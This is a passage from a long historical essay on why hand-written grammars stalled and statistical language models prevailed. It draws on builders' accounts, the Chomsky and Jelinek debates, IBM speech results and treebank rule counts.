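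Bender couldn't handle the choice among analyses by hand. In 2001 and 2002 she worked at the company YY Technologies on Jacy, a grammar of Japanese built on the same theory. One of her jobs was to maintain weights on the rules so that the parser would prefer the right analysis. There was no systematic way to set them. The weights were "extremely brittle", since any change to the grammar could upset them, and "next to impossible to maintain". The remedy was to have a statistical program learn the preferences. The grammar produces all its analyses of a sentence, and an annotator picks the right one by answering small questions, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The program then learns from thousands of these choices which features good analyses tend to have.

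This is the best evidence from any builder on where hand-writing fails, because Bender tried writing both the rules and the preferences. People went on writing the rules by hand for another two decades, but gave up writing the preferences almost at once. XIP made its choices by applying hand-written rules in a fixed order, so some of the leaks Roux saw in his grammar may have come from the difficulty of writing preferences by hand.

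The makers also want different things from a grammar than Roux did. DELPH-IN, the international consortium that develops the English Resource Grammar, tries to serve both linguistics and practical applications. Linguists use the grammar to test whether analyses of hundreds of constructions can all be right at once, which is too much for anyone to check on paper. The practical application with the most users was a language-teaching program at Stanford, used by tens of thousands of schoolchildren. Its version of the grammar includes deliberately wrong rules that match common mistakes, so when a parse uses one, the program can give the child feedback on that mistake. Bender and Emerson report that the program improved the results of children who were behind. Other groups used the grammar to find negated statements in medical texts, where it tended to be right about the ones it found but to miss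 many others.

The University of Oslo, describing its own parsing research, says that rule-based parsers "typically do not scale easily to free text" because of the cost of development and the amount of computation. It considers parsers that analyse meaning too expensive for any single company or university to develop. Zamaraeva and colleagues acknowledge that large grammars of this type exist for only a handful of languages, and that only the English one is big enough to handle 94 per cent of news text.

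Bender and Emerson say that by 2018 a neural parser trained on analyses from the grammar was slightly more accurate than a parser that used the grammar itself. They still consider the grammar useful as a source of training data, and its makers have since found it useful for measurement too.

In a 2025 study, Zamaraeva and colleagues used the grammar to parse the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles and imitations by six language models, which were given the headline and the first three words. The journalists used the available constructions more evenly than any of the models did, and used about twice as many different dictionary entries as each model. Only the journalists wrote "a law that..." with a clause. Journalists also differed more from each other than from the models, so the researchers describe a model as a kind of average author.

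The models were small and from 2023, and the results cover only one kind of news writing. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences in individual common constructions were statistically significant, though the overall difference in variety remained. *More Aligned, Less Diverse* (2026) uses the same grammar to compare two generations of language models, partly because the grammar is designed to reject ungrammatical strings of words.

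These studies hint at what the models learned, though they can't show why grammars stalled. The models sometimes used constructions that hardly appeared in the journalists' sample, such as the pairing of two mass nouns in "sand and gravel", which can take either "has" or "have". Somebody had to notice that oddity and write it into the grammar, while the models picked it up from text.

### Learning the dictionary, or adding knowledge

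Linas Vepstas, who maintains the Link Grammar parser, also wants to learn the grammar from text, but in a form that people can read. Davy Temperley, Daniel Sleator and John Lafferty created Link Grammar in the early 1990s. Its dictionary gives every word a set of connectors, like the tabs and sockets of a jigsaw piece. For example, "the" has a connector that points right to a noun, and a noun has a matching one that points left. A sentence is grammatical if all its words can link up without any links crossing. The dictionary contains the whole grammar, with no separate rules for phrases.

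In *Learning Language from a Large (Unannotated) Corpus* (2014), Vepstas and Ben Goertzel proposed a way to produce such a dictionary automatically. A program would count which words occur together more often than chance predicts, and link the most strongly associated pairs in each sentence. It would then use these links to identify each word's connectors, and merge words with similar connectors into classes. This would remove most of the labour, and people could still inspect the grammar. But the program could run into trouble if, as Gross's tables suggest, all verbs differ when examined closely enough. It would have to decide how much difference to ignore, and a list of word classes gives it only crude ways to do so, whereas a language model doesn't have to sort words into classes.

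Marjorie McShane and Sergei Nirenburg, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, think that grammars and language models both lack meaning. TechTalks' *Why neural networks aren’t fit for natural language understanding* sets out the argument of their book *Linguistics for the Age of AI*, with comments from McShane. Its examples include "Elaine poked the kid with the stick", which has the same structure as the sentence about Bill and the telescope, and "I made her duck", which could be about cooking or a thrown rock. To resolve such ambiguities, McShane and Nirenburg propose agents that combine a grammar with a dictionary of meanings, an ontology and a model of the situation. The agents would work in six stages, from identifying the roles of the words to reasoning about the situation, and would ask a person when they weren't confident.

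McShane rejects the usual objection that putting all this knowledge in by hand takes too long. She denies that this "knowledge bottleneck" exists and says "there is simply work that needs to be done". People would write a high-quality core, and the agent would learn most of the rest by reading and talking. She thinks the main barrier is that funders don't pay for this sort of research.

She may be right about the funding, but it is hard to tell, because much of the design existed only on paper when TechTalks described it. A working agent that got better as people added knowledge would be good evidence. Meanwhile, the claim that language models lack meaning has become harder to defend. Below the article, a reader reports trying the examples on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Told that the speaker was in the kitchen, GPT-3 answered that she ate the duck, and told that the speaker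 was in the woods, it answered that she ducked behind a tree. But when the reader said that Elaine was holding a stick and asked what the kid was holding, it answered "A baseball bat." Two right answers reported by one reader don't prove much, but nobody had written GPT-3 an ontology linking kitchens to cooking. McShane and Nirenburg could be right that parsers needed knowledge but wrong that people have to supply it explicitly.

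### NLP++ and rules written by AI agents

David de Hilster created NLP++, a programming language for text analysis, with Amnon Meyers about thirty years ago. An NLP++ program is a series of passes, each of which reads the tree from the previous pass and adds to it or changes it. Rules can call ordinary program code and query a knowledge base. The design is very similar to that of XIP, which has ordered layers, calls to Python and ontologies.

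In VisualText's *NLP++ Was Not Invented. It Was Deduced*, de Hilster writes that rule-based language processing "was never actually shown to be wrong". He attributes its failure to two things. First, each project invented its own tools, so its knowledge was lost when the project ended and the next team had to start over. Second, "coverage grew with headcount", while statistical systems grew with data and computing power, which were easier to buy.

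The account of wasted work is too sweeping. DELPH-IN has had a shared notation for grammars since the early 2000s, and at least four parsing programs can run the same grammar files. Its starter kit, the Grammar Matrix, lets people begin a grammar of a new language with material from existing ones. This is very close to what de Hilster says the field never had. Over twenty years, it has made collaboration easier and helped the grammars last longer, but English is still the only language with a grammar of this kind that covers most news text. A shared notation may be necessary for rule-based work to accumulate, but it evidently isn't enough.

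The point about headcount is much stronger. De Hilster says that AI coding agents have removed the labour problem. He runs a program on some text and looks for errors in the parse tree. An agent finds the cause, forms a hypothesis about the language and proposes a new pass, and de Hilster decides whether the hypothesis is true, which takes "five minutes rather than five days". Regression tests then check that nothing else has changed.

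The evidence for this is mixed and comes from de Hilster himself. VisualText's *8 Weeks with Claude and NLP++* describes his work with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He estimates that Claude multiplied his normal output by five to ten, but much of that output was C++ and TypeScript code for the software around NLP++, which he knew thoroughly. Claude was also good at improving existing NLP++ programs. It collected new texts, ran a program on them, and found and filled gaps in the rules and dictionary, mostly without instructions.

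Writing new programs went less well. With almost no guidance, Claude built almost 40 extractors for de Hilster, which are programs that pull a particular kind of information out of text. The ones for simple things like telephone numbers and email addresses were fairly good, but those for bank transactions and names in running text were not. De Hilster concluded that most of the extractors needed heavy coaching or a complete rewrite, though he doesn't give an error rate for any of them. His trial therefore supports a smaller claim than his essay makes. Agents can quickly extend a sound set of rules when an expert supervises them, but such experts are still scarce.

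De Hilster has a large stake in the bigger claim, since he plans to offer ready-made extractors and certification in NLP++ and already has a textbook. More independent evidence may come from researchers who write other kinds of grammar. *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering* (2026) describes controlled experiments comparing grammars of Cantonese and English written by language models with grammars written by linguists. One experiment requires one grammar to handle several constructions at once. The researchers consider this harder than writing rules for one construction because the rules interact, as they do in any large grammar.

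Those interactions also complicate de Hilster's forecast that NLP++ will eventually take over everything language models do. He reasons that a language model has to work out each idiom afresh in every document, whereas a rule, once written, handles it for good, so coverage can only go up. But a new rule can spoil old results, which is why the regression tests are needed, and even a correct addition can make more work for the parser. After the English Resource Grammar gained its second entry for "law", the parser had to consider both entries in every sentence containing the word. If agents can write rules a hundred times faster, they will also produce competing analyses a hundred times faster, and a person or a program will have to choose among them.

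### Who tells the story, and when

All these accounts come from people who built something large or stayed with it for a long time. A linguist who worked on one of Microsoft's seven grammars for three years and then changed jobs presumably has views on why the work was hard, but interviewers seldom look for such people. We know Gross's case partly through Laporte, who openly admired him. Bender helped build the grammars that she and Emerson survey. People who had lost faith in grammars by 1995 mostly left, so the builders who remain are more likely than average to think the work was worthwhile.

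Roux, who stayed for decades and then lost faith, is an exception.

Nearly every builder's diagnosis also fits what they are doing next. Vepstas thinks people shouldn't have to write the dictionary, and has a plan for learning it automatically. McShane and Nirenburg think knowledge was missing, and design agents that have it. De Hilster thinks the field needed a common language and cheap labour, and he now has both. The builders may have chosen these projects because their diagnoses were right, so the fit is no reason to dismiss the diagnoses, but it does make a builder's confidence very weak evidence for them.

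Dates are more useful for judging how much hindsight shaped these accounts. Gross published his counts in 1984, when nobody knew how language processing would turn out, so he can't have shaped them to fit the outcome. Bender described the Japanese rule weights some twenty years after the event, when the consensus was that programs should learn such preferences. Her story is still credible because she names the company and a particular job she couldn't do. De Hilster's explanation that rules lost only because they were slow to write is the most vulnerable to hindsight, because he was already using a tool that writes them quickly.

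| Builder | System | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Roux | XIP, about 20 years, 60,000 rules for English | Rules leak, and a parser can't make use of enough context | Language models, with rules to supervise them |
| Maurice Gross | Tables of 12,000 to 15,000 French verb entries, from about 1970 | Verbs all behave differently, and linguists didn't check | Describe words one at a time |
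| Flickinger, Bender and colleagues | English Resource Grammar, 33 years, 398 rules and 44,366 entries | Grammars cost too much, and nobody can rank analyses by hand | Hand-written rules with learned preferences |
| Linas Vepstas | Link Grammar, from the early 1990s | People have to write the dictionary | Learn it from text and keep it readable |
| McShane and Nirenburg | Language-using agents, mostly unbuilt when TechTalks described them | Too little meaning and knowledge, and too little funding | A hand-made core that the agent extends |
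| David de Hilster | NLP++, about 30 years | No common language, and slow manual work | NLP++, with AI agents to write the rules |

The builders agree most strongly that they end up recording facts about one word at a time, whether they write rules, tables or connectors. Tens of thousands of entries is a normal size. They also agree that this takes a great deal of skilled labour, although Gross and McShane consider it feasible and Roux doesn't think any amount would have been enough. Several add that the sentence alone doesn't contain enough information to choose the right reading. Roux calls the missing part context, McShane and Nirenburg call it meaning, and de Hilster gives NLP++ a knowledge base that stores which company an article mentioned two paragraphs earlier.

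Other grammar builders disagree about whether more labour would have solved the problem. None of them reports how much accuracy each additional year of work added, and the disagreement can't be settled without that information.

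## The rule-based versus statistical debate in the field's own papers and surveys

Most of the grammar builders explained in hindsight why their work had stalled. Papers from the 1950s to the 1990s record what people believed while rule-based and statistical methods were still competing, so they are a useful check on those memories.

Both approaches are as old as the field. Millière and Buckner's *The Shift from Symbolic AI to Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing* traces the statistical approach to the mathematician Warren Weaver, who proposed in 1949 that computers could translate using statistical techniques. Weaver drew on Claude Shannon's information theory, which treated a message as a sequence of symbols produced by a random process. Linguists of the time also commonly classified words by the other words they occurred with. Noam Chomsky then argued that such statistical patterns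 could not explain grammar.

### Chomsky's case against counting words

In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless." Presumably nobody had ever said either one, so he reasoned that any statistical model would rule out both on the same grounds. But English speakers recognise the first as grammatical, though meaningless, and the second as a jumble. He concluded that probabilistic models offer "no particular insight" into some basic questions about syntax.

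This works against a model that gives a probability of zero to everything it hasn't seen. It doesn't work against one that sorts words into classes. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried a model that gets from each word to the next by way of a hidden class:

P(next word | word) = the sum, over all classes, of P(class | word) × P(next word | class)

"Colorless" may never have come directly before "green" in the training text, but the pair still gets a probability above zero if "colorless" tends to come before the same class of words as other adjectives do and "green" is in that class. Pereira's program worked out 16 word classes from newspaper text without any information about adjectives or nouns. It made Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as his "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Nobody could have done this in 1957, because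 computing power and machine-readable text were both lacking.

Chomsky's other argument was that n-gram models miss dependencies between distant words. An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. In "The man who said that the telescopes were broken is arriving today", "is" has to agree with "man", and n must be at least nine to include both. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words there are 20,000⁹, or about 5 × 10³⁸, possible nine-word sequences, so nearly every one in a new text will be absent from the training data. Engineers had been encouraged by a theorem that n-gram statistics capture all the information in a text in the limit, as n grows. But Church (2011) explains in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* that Chomsky saw that a practical system has to stop at three words, or perhaps five.

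Agreement by itself needs very little memory, since a grammar can have one set of symbols for singular sentences and another for plural ones. Chomsky's harder case was a clause inside another clause, between paired words such as "either ... or" and "if ... then". Each opening word needs its partner, and speakers can in principle nest these pairs to any depth. Chomsky proved that no device with a fixed number of states can keep track of them all, whereas a context-free grammar can.

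Kenneth Church, who helped revive statistical methods around 1990, accepts the proof but argues that real texts seldom contain more than two or three levels of nesting, and that engineers who tried to handle rare long-distance cases usually broke more sentences than they fixed.

Chomsky had wider reasons for ignoring collections of text. According to *An Overview of Empirical Natural Language Processing* (Brill and Mooney, 1997), he wanted linguists to study how children learn language and what all languages have in common, and he believed that most of language is innate. Programmers borrowed his formalism to try to write a complete grammar of English for a computer, but he had never promised that this would work, and these views did not imply that it would.

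### Speech recognition at IBM

Statistical methods came back through speech recognition. The fullest account from the time is Church and Mercer's *Introduction to the Special Issue on Computational Linguistics Using Large Corpora* (1993). It gives the figures, but it was written partly by someone on the winning side, since Robert Mercer belonged to the IBM group that led the revival.

In the early 1970s the US defence research agency, DARPA, funded speech systems that used grammar and meaning to work out what a speaker had said. Sound alone isn't enough. In many American dialects "writer" and "rider" are nearly identical, so a listener who hears "Joe is a rider of novels" will take it as "writer". One of the DARPA systems was called HWIM, for "Hear What I Mean", and its designers plainly knew that the rest of the sentence mattered. Roux's remark that his Xerox team discovered this "very early"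 is therefore quite believable, though others had discovered it earlier.

In 1972 IBM moved a speech system from Raleigh, North Carolina, to its laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, where Fred Jelinek came to lead the work. Experts had tuned the system's penalties and bonuses by hand, and it got 35 per cent of test sentences right. The Yorktown group restated the problem in Shannon's terms. The program should choose the sentence with the highest value of

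P(sentence) × P(sound | sentence)

The first factor is the probability that someone would say the sentence, and it is higher for "writer of novels" than for "rider of novels". A program that estimates this probability is a language model. The second factor measures how well the sentence fits the sound, and it is nearly the same for "writer" and "rider". The group estimated the system's numbers from recordings, then removed parts of the experts' work to see the effect.

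| Version of the system | Sentences correct |
|---|---|
| Original, with hand-tuned numbers | 35% |
| Trained, with a pronouncing dictionary and pronunciation rules | 83% |
| Trained, with one pronunciation for each word | 75% |
| Trained, with each word pronounced as it is spelled | 43% |

Church and Mercer draw attention to the last row. A program that modeled the pronunciation of "through" as "tuh huh ruh oh uu guh huh" still beat the version that experts had tuned. The experts' knowledge did help, since the dictionary added 32 percentage points and the rules for alternative pronunciations added another 8. But the experts couldn't set the numbers well. Two of them spent several weeks preparing starting values for the new system, and the search was then so slow that it got through only 10 of the 100 test sentences. After training on 200 sentences, the system got 77 right. Bender had much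 the same trouble thirty years later with the weights on her Japanese grammar.

The test was easy by later standards, because all the sentences came from an artificial grammar that fitted on one sheet of paper. The group kept replacing hand-made parts with trained ones, and by the summer of 1977 it had reached 95 per cent.

The language models that came out of this work were mostly trigram models, which use only the two previous words as context, far less than a parser has. Church and Mercer hoped that parsers would one day do better, but in 1993 they found them "less useful for predicting what the speaker is likely to say". This counts against the idea that grammars stalled because they lacked context. In speech recognition, at least, grammars lost out to models that used less context but could weigh it statistically.

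### "Every time I fire a linguist"

Jelinek is famous for saying that his speech recognition system got better every time he fired a linguist. He probably said something like it, but nobody has established the exact words. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* collects the versions. Jelinek remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988, and noted that the workshop's published report left it out. The speech researcher Roger Moore remembered "Every time we fire a phonetician/linguist", from a different workshop in 1985.

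Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, traces the remark to the text of Jelinek's 1988 talk, but doubts whether the text was ever published. A tribute quoted in *very sad news* (2010) points to a 1996 article in which Jelinek discussed where the joke came from. In 2004, Jelinek gave a prize lecture called "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists".

In his own version, Jelinek says that linguists leave, but not that he dismissed them. Neither version is evidence about the value of linguists, because the system was improving throughout those years and its performance would also have gone up whenever an engineer left. The table of IBM results is much better evidence, and it shows that the linguists' dictionary helped a great deal.

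Jelinek wasn't especially proud of his own models either. In a comment below Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010), the linguist Mark Liberman recalls that Jelinek's favourite word for n-gram models was "moronic". Liberman thinks Jelinek meant it as a challenge to everyone, himself included, to do better, and that Jelinek found it hard to do so.

### Tests that everyone had to take

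Before the late 1980s, research groups usually tested their systems on their own examples, so nobody could compare the results. DARPA changed this by giving every group the same data and scoring their systems on the same unseen test material. According to Church and Mercer, every paper that reported speech recognition results at the main speech conference of 1988 used the same DARPA collection, which had been released only a few months before the deadline for abstracts.

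DARPA then brought speech and language researchers together in a series of workshops from 1989 to 1994. Bob Moore, who came from the grammar side, describes the effect in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*. When he first heard Jelinek explain n-grams in 1984, he was "sure Fred's approach could not possibly be useful". About five years later he began meeting Jelinek regularly at DARPA's events. He later counted the statistical papers at the field's main conference and found a great many.

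Hand-written rules could also do well in shared tests. In the Message Understanding Conferences, another American series, systems read news reports of terrorist attacks and filled in forms with the attackers, targets and victims. FASTUS, a leading 1992 entry from the research institute SRI, used hand-written patterns. But its designers had given up on parsing whole sentences, because short patterns were faster and did better on the test. Systems earned credit for finding the victim's name, but not for correctly analysing the rest of the sentence.

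John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had objected to such scores long before. He chaired the committee whose 1966 report led to the collapse of American funding for machine translation. In a 1969 letter on speech recognition, which Church summarises, Pierce complained that a system could be 95 per cent correct under one set of conditions and much less accurate under another. He also called pattern matching "artful deception" and thought it likely to succeed faster than science. Church considers the objection unanswered. A shared test fixes the conditions, but researchers then work on whatever the test measures.

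### What each side said

The grammar writers' best argument was that a rule covers cases nobody has seen. A linguist who has written the rule for the passive can apply it to a new verb, and if the rule is wrong, anyone can read it and see why. A trained program needs many examples, and people can't read it to see why it made a choice. Pereira's classes partly answer the first objection, because they let a program apply what it has learned about familiar words to rare ones, but there was no good answer to the second in the 1990s.

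On the other side, Steven Abney made the strongest case in his mid-1990s essay calling statistical methods indispensable. His best example is the phrase "the a are of I", which looks like nonsense. But an are is a unit of area (a hundredth of a hectare), and letters can be labels, so the phrase can mean a particular plot within a region called I. A grammar that covers English properly has to allow this reading, as well as "the museums of tourist saws". Such readings are grammatical but very unlikely, and a program needs probabilities to express that. Abney also thought that Chomsky had refuted n-grams, not statistics in general, since one can attach probabilities to a context-free grammar just as easily.

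Martin Kay, who had worked on parsing and translation since the late 1950s, agreed that grammars produce too many readings but denied that this was a fault in them. In a 2005 speech he said that choosing among the readings depends on what is true and on what people are likely to believe or want, so it isn't a linguistic question. Counts of neighbouring words stand in for that knowledge, and Kay called them an "ignorance model". He said they might be the best available stopgap, but nobody should expect much from them.

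Kay was right that parsers lacked knowledge of the world, and his objection was fair as applied to trigrams. A model can learn next to nothing about telescopes from how often "with" follows "man". But he was wrong if he thought that statistics over text could never supply that knowledge, since later language models learned a great deal of it from longer stretches of much more text.

Kay and Abney also disagreed about what the field was for. Kay held that "computational linguistics is trying to do what linguists do in a computational manner". Abney (2010), in *Data-Intensive Experimental Linguistics*, quotes this and answers that the field is not a branch of linguistics. If Kay is right, a parser that scores 90 per cent by methods that teach us nothing about English has failed, even though an engineer would be delighted with it.

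Karen Sparck Jones was a Cambridge computer scientist who had used statistics to search documents since the 1960s. In *How much has information technology contributed to linguistics?*, Sparck Jones (1997) argues that computers had much to offer linguists, who could use them to analyse large amounts of data and test formal models. In practice, she finds, most of the work had taken place inside computational linguistics, a new field with its own largely practical motives. Baldwin and Kordoni (2011), in *The Interaction between Linguistics and Computational Linguistics*, write that computational linguistics drew heavily on linguistic theory in its early days, but that the relationship was never as productive as people had expected.

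Despite the debate, many working systems, including Collins's parser, combined rules with statistics. Neural models can also be combined with rules. Kim describes a translation program that uses a grammar to rearrange phrases and a language model to translate them. In the sentence "I'm walking on air", the model's best Japanese translation of "walking on air" describes someone literally walking in the sky, and it scores −4.2. A person can add a rule that translates the idiom as being very excited and give it a score of 0, the highest possible, so the program picks it. Kim lists this kind of control among the advantages of explicit rules, along with needing less data. But explicit rules are inflexible, and an early mistake spoils every later step.

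### Counting papers and products

Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, write that the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few of any other kind ten years later. Bob Moore and Jelinek, who came from opposite camps, counted separately and found the same steep rise in statistical papers. Church plots both surveys in one graph.

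In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning used a program to group words that tend to occur in the same papers into topics, such as one containing "model", "probability" and "distribution". They ran it on about 12,500 papers and averaged each topic's share over all the papers from each year. The probability topic began to climb in 1988. Of the ten papers from that year that were most typical of the new methods, six were about speech or had authors who had already published on it, and only one appeared at the ACL's annual conference. So the new methods came from speech research, as Church and Mercer said at the time, and the ACL's main conference was not the first to accept them.

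Work on unification, the kind of feature matching that the English Resource Grammar relies on, peaked around 1990, so development of that grammar began just as its approach was going out of fashion. Papers about meaning and understanding declined even more clearly between 1978 and 2001. Word counts don't distinguish papers that use probabilities from papers that criticize them, but over thousands of papers this hardly matters.

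These counts show what researchers worked on and what reviewers accepted, but not which method was better. A young researcher in 1995 might have chosen statistics because it worked, because DARPA paid for it, or because a treebank and a standard score let them finish a paper by the deadline. Church remembers that his generation wanted only "a seat at the table", and admits that afterwards there was "no longer much room for anything else".

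*Rule-based Information Extraction is Dead! Long Live Rule-based Information Extraction Systems!* (Chiticariu, Li and Reiss, 2013) provides the best evidence that papers can mislead. It compares published research with the products companies sold for finding names of people, companies and other things in text. All three authors worked at IBM.

| | Rules only | Both | Machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
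| 177 research papers, 2003–2012 | 3.5% | 21% | 75% |
| 41 commercial products, 2013 | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Products from large vendors only | 67% | 17% | 17% |

Chiticariu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two rows to what academics and companies value. The rows should look alike if companies were just adopting the best research a few years late. Suppose a customer wants people's names without "Mr" or "Dr". A programmer can make that change in a rule-based system by deleting a few rules, but a trained program needs retraining. Customers also disagree about what counts as a "product" or as "revenue", so there is no standard test. Chiticariu and colleagues add that academics notice the work of writing rules but overlook the work of labelling data.

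They also found that researchers hid their rules behind phrases like "dependency restrictions" and "seed dictionaries". This is good evidence of what reviewers rewarded, and it means the share of papers that used some rules was probably higher than the table shows.

The survey is weaker evidence about quality. IBM itself sold rule-based products, and the survey relied on analysts' reports and sales literature to classify the other companies' products. Customers might have preferred rules because they were better, or because companies had already paid for them. Finding names is also a far smaller job than parsing. A few hundred patterns can do it well, so the popularity of rules for that task doesn't suggest that a grammar of 60,000 rules would have sold.

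### Church's pendulum

By 2011 Church had begun to worry that his side had won too completely. He described the field as a pendulum swinging about every twenty years, from statistics in the 1950s to rules and logic in the 1970s and back to statistics in the 1990s. He suggested, with a question mark, that rules would return in the 2010s. A reviewer objected that the pattern doesn't fit the 1930s, and Church said he drew the curve to make a point and did not fit it to data.

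His reasoning is more convincing than his curve. In the early 1990s, after funding cuts, he and his colleagues chose easy problems, such as labelling words with their parts of speech, which dep-end mostly on neighbouring words. He called this picking low-hanging fruit, and expected the easy problems to run out. The next generation would then face the problems that Chomsky, Pierce and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had pointed out, and would need to know about them.

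One of his examples comes from comments that telephone operators at AT&T had written down. Loaded terms like "Mickey Mouse" were good news for AT&T if they described a competitor and bad news if they described AT&T. Many classifiers of the time were linear, which means that they added up a score for each feature of a text. Suppose that every comment contains either an insult or a compliment. The classifier starts from a score b, adds i for an insult and u if the comment is about AT&T, and calls the comment good news if the total is above zero. It then needs all of the following:

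- compliment to AT&T: b + u > 0
- insult to a competitor: b + i > 0
- compliment to a competitor: b < 0
- insult to AT&T: b + i + u < 0

Adding the first two gives 2b + i + u > 0, and adding the last two gives 2b + i + u < 0. These can't both be true, so no amount of training data will help. The classifier needs a feature that combines the insult with its target. A parser can provide one, and Roux's team used XIP this way in the 2016 contest. Church expected that translation programs would also use richer and richer linguistic representations.

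Church was right that simple statistics would run into the limits their critics had described, but he expected the next generation to return to rules. Church and Liberman concede that it rebelled by turning to neural networks instead. A neural network with an intermediate layer can learn the combined feature itself, so it avoids the contradiction without a parser.

### Chomsky and language models

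Also in 2011, at a symposium at MIT, Chomsky said that researchers doing statistical work on language had an odd notion of success, "approximating unanalyzed data". Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He pointed out that search engines, speech recognition and translation all relied on trained models. He also repeated Pereira's test with a cruder model and books printed between 1800 and 1954, which couldn't contain Chomsky's sentence. The grammatical string still came out about 10,000 times as probable as the jumbled one.

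Norvig mainly argued that language doesn't have the tidy structure Chomsky was looking for. Schoolchildren learn "i before e, except after c", but in ordinary text "ie" is more common than "ei" even after "c", as in "science" and "species". A table of frequencies is more accurate than the rhyme. Norvig granted that nobody can understand a model by reading billions of numbers one at a time, but thought people could still learn from its behaviour. Like Kay and Abney, the two men had different goals, and Chomsky could answer that even a perfect prediction of what people say doesn't explain why they say that and not something else.

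Large language models intensified the dispute. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that these models learn grammar from text without a built-in grammar, which Chomsky's followers had said was impossible. He also claimed that they are better theories of language than anything generative linguists had produced. The linguist Roni Katzir replied the same year in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*. Katzir objected that the models learn from far more language than any child hears, don't explain why human languages resemble one another, and don't distinguish what is grammatical from what is probable.

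The objection about data is reasonable, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, some 3,000 times the perhaps 100 million words a ten-year-old has heard. GPT-3's success therefore can't show that a child could learn the same way, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that no general learner could extract grammar from text at all. Katzir is also right that probability and grammaticality are different, because a short sentence with a mistake in it can easily be more probable than a long correct one. Researchers can get round this by comparing sentences that differ in only one word, which has become a standard way to test what grammar a model has learned.

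None of this bears much on Roux's grammar, because people on both sides tend to confuse two questions. Chomsky, Piantadosi and Katzir argue about whether language has rules and how people come to know them. Roux, Gross and the other builders wanted to know whether people can write all the rules down in a form a parser can use. English could be perfectly regular and still have too many regularities for any team to record, or it could be full of exceptions that a large enough team would eventually list, as Gross's did for French verbs. A language model that learns subject–verb agreement may well have learned a rule, so its success shows that nobody had to write the rule down, but not that linguists had nothing to describe.

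More recent statements separate the questions more clearly. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), argue that the models are informative about how people learn and process language, but don't replace theories of its structure. Roux's June 2026 verdict that parsers like his "could never work" is about the other question. The researchers who asked language models to write grammars of Cantonese and English in 2026 evidently think these languages have rules that can be written down, even if people no longer have to write them all.

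## Counts of rules, failures and competing readings

Roux compared language to sand that leaks through the fingers. If he is right, new text should keep requiring new rules, however many a grammar already has. Researchers have tested this by counting the rules in a growing treebank. Others have counted the sentences a large grammar couldn't parse, and the analyses it produced for the sentences it could parse.

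### How rules accumulate

Krotov, Hepple and colleagues (1998), in *Compacting the Penn Treebank Grammar*, read a grammar off the trees of the Penn Treebank. Wherever a tree showed a noun phrase consisting of a determiner and a noun, their program recorded the rule NP → Det Noun, unless the rule was already on its list. They had hoped that the list would level off. After more than a million words it had 17,529 rules and was still growing, roughly with the square root of the amount of text:

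R = k√n

In the formula R = k√n, R is the number of different rules and n is the number of words read. With 17,529 rules at one million words, k = 17,529 / 1,000 ≈ 17.5. The number of new rules per word is the slope of this curve, k / (2√n), which keeps falling as n grows but never reaches zero.

| Words read | Different rules | Words until the next new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,750 | 11 |
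| 1 million | 17,500 | 114 |
| 100 million | 175,000 | 1,140 |

Only the middle row comes from the treebank. The others assume that the curve has the same shape throughout. After a million words, a new rule was still appearing about every 114 words, or every five or six newspaper sentences.

Most of these rules had little effect on parsing accuracy. In the 15,421-rule grammar that Krotov and colleagues used for parsing tests, 53 per cent of the rules had occurred only once in the treebank. When they deleted all of those, precision went from 77.9 to 77.7 per cent and recall from 70.6 to 70.8. The square-root formula predicts that about half the rules will have occurred once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that the next rule will be new at roughly the number of rules seen once divided by the amount of text read. This matches the slope of the curve only if half the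 rules have occurred once.

A trained parser doesn't need a complete list of rules. If it splits rules into parts, it can combine those parts into rules that never occurred in its training sentences, as Collins explains in *Head-Driven Statistical Models for NL Parsing*. People who write rules by hand get a similar benefit from choosing general ones. The argument over how far this approach can go began with noun phrases.

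### Sampson's noun phrases

In 1987 the British linguist Geoffrey Sampson sorted 8,328 noun phrases from a British treebank into patterns, counting two phrases as the same pattern if their immediate parts had the same labels in the same order. He found 747 patterns. The most common, a determiner followed by a noun, occurred 1,135 times, while 468 occurred only once. Sampson found no gap in the frequencies that might separate normal constructions from deviant ones, and concluded that "the enterprise of formulating watertight generative grammars appears doomed to failure".

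Taylor, Grover and Briscoe (1989), in *The Syntactic Regularity of English Noun Phrases*, went back to the same treebank and objected that a pattern isn't a rule. Sampson's trees were flat, which means that nearly every word before the noun was an immediate part of the whole phrase. "The car", "the old car" and "the big old car" therefore had three different patterns, and further adjectives would produce more without end. A grammar with intermediate phrases needs only four rules for all of them:

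- NP → Det N1
- N1 → AP N1
- AP → Adjective
- N1 → Noun

N1 is a noun phrase without its determiner, and AP is an adjective phrase. The rule N1 → AP N1 can apply to its own output, so it can add any number of adjectives.

Common rules can produce rare patterns. Suppose a third of all N1s expand by the rule N1 → AP N1. Then two-thirds of noun phrases have no adjective, two-ninths have one, and about one in 365 has five. A short grammar would produce a long tail of rare patterns like Sampson's, so the tail can't rule out such a grammar.

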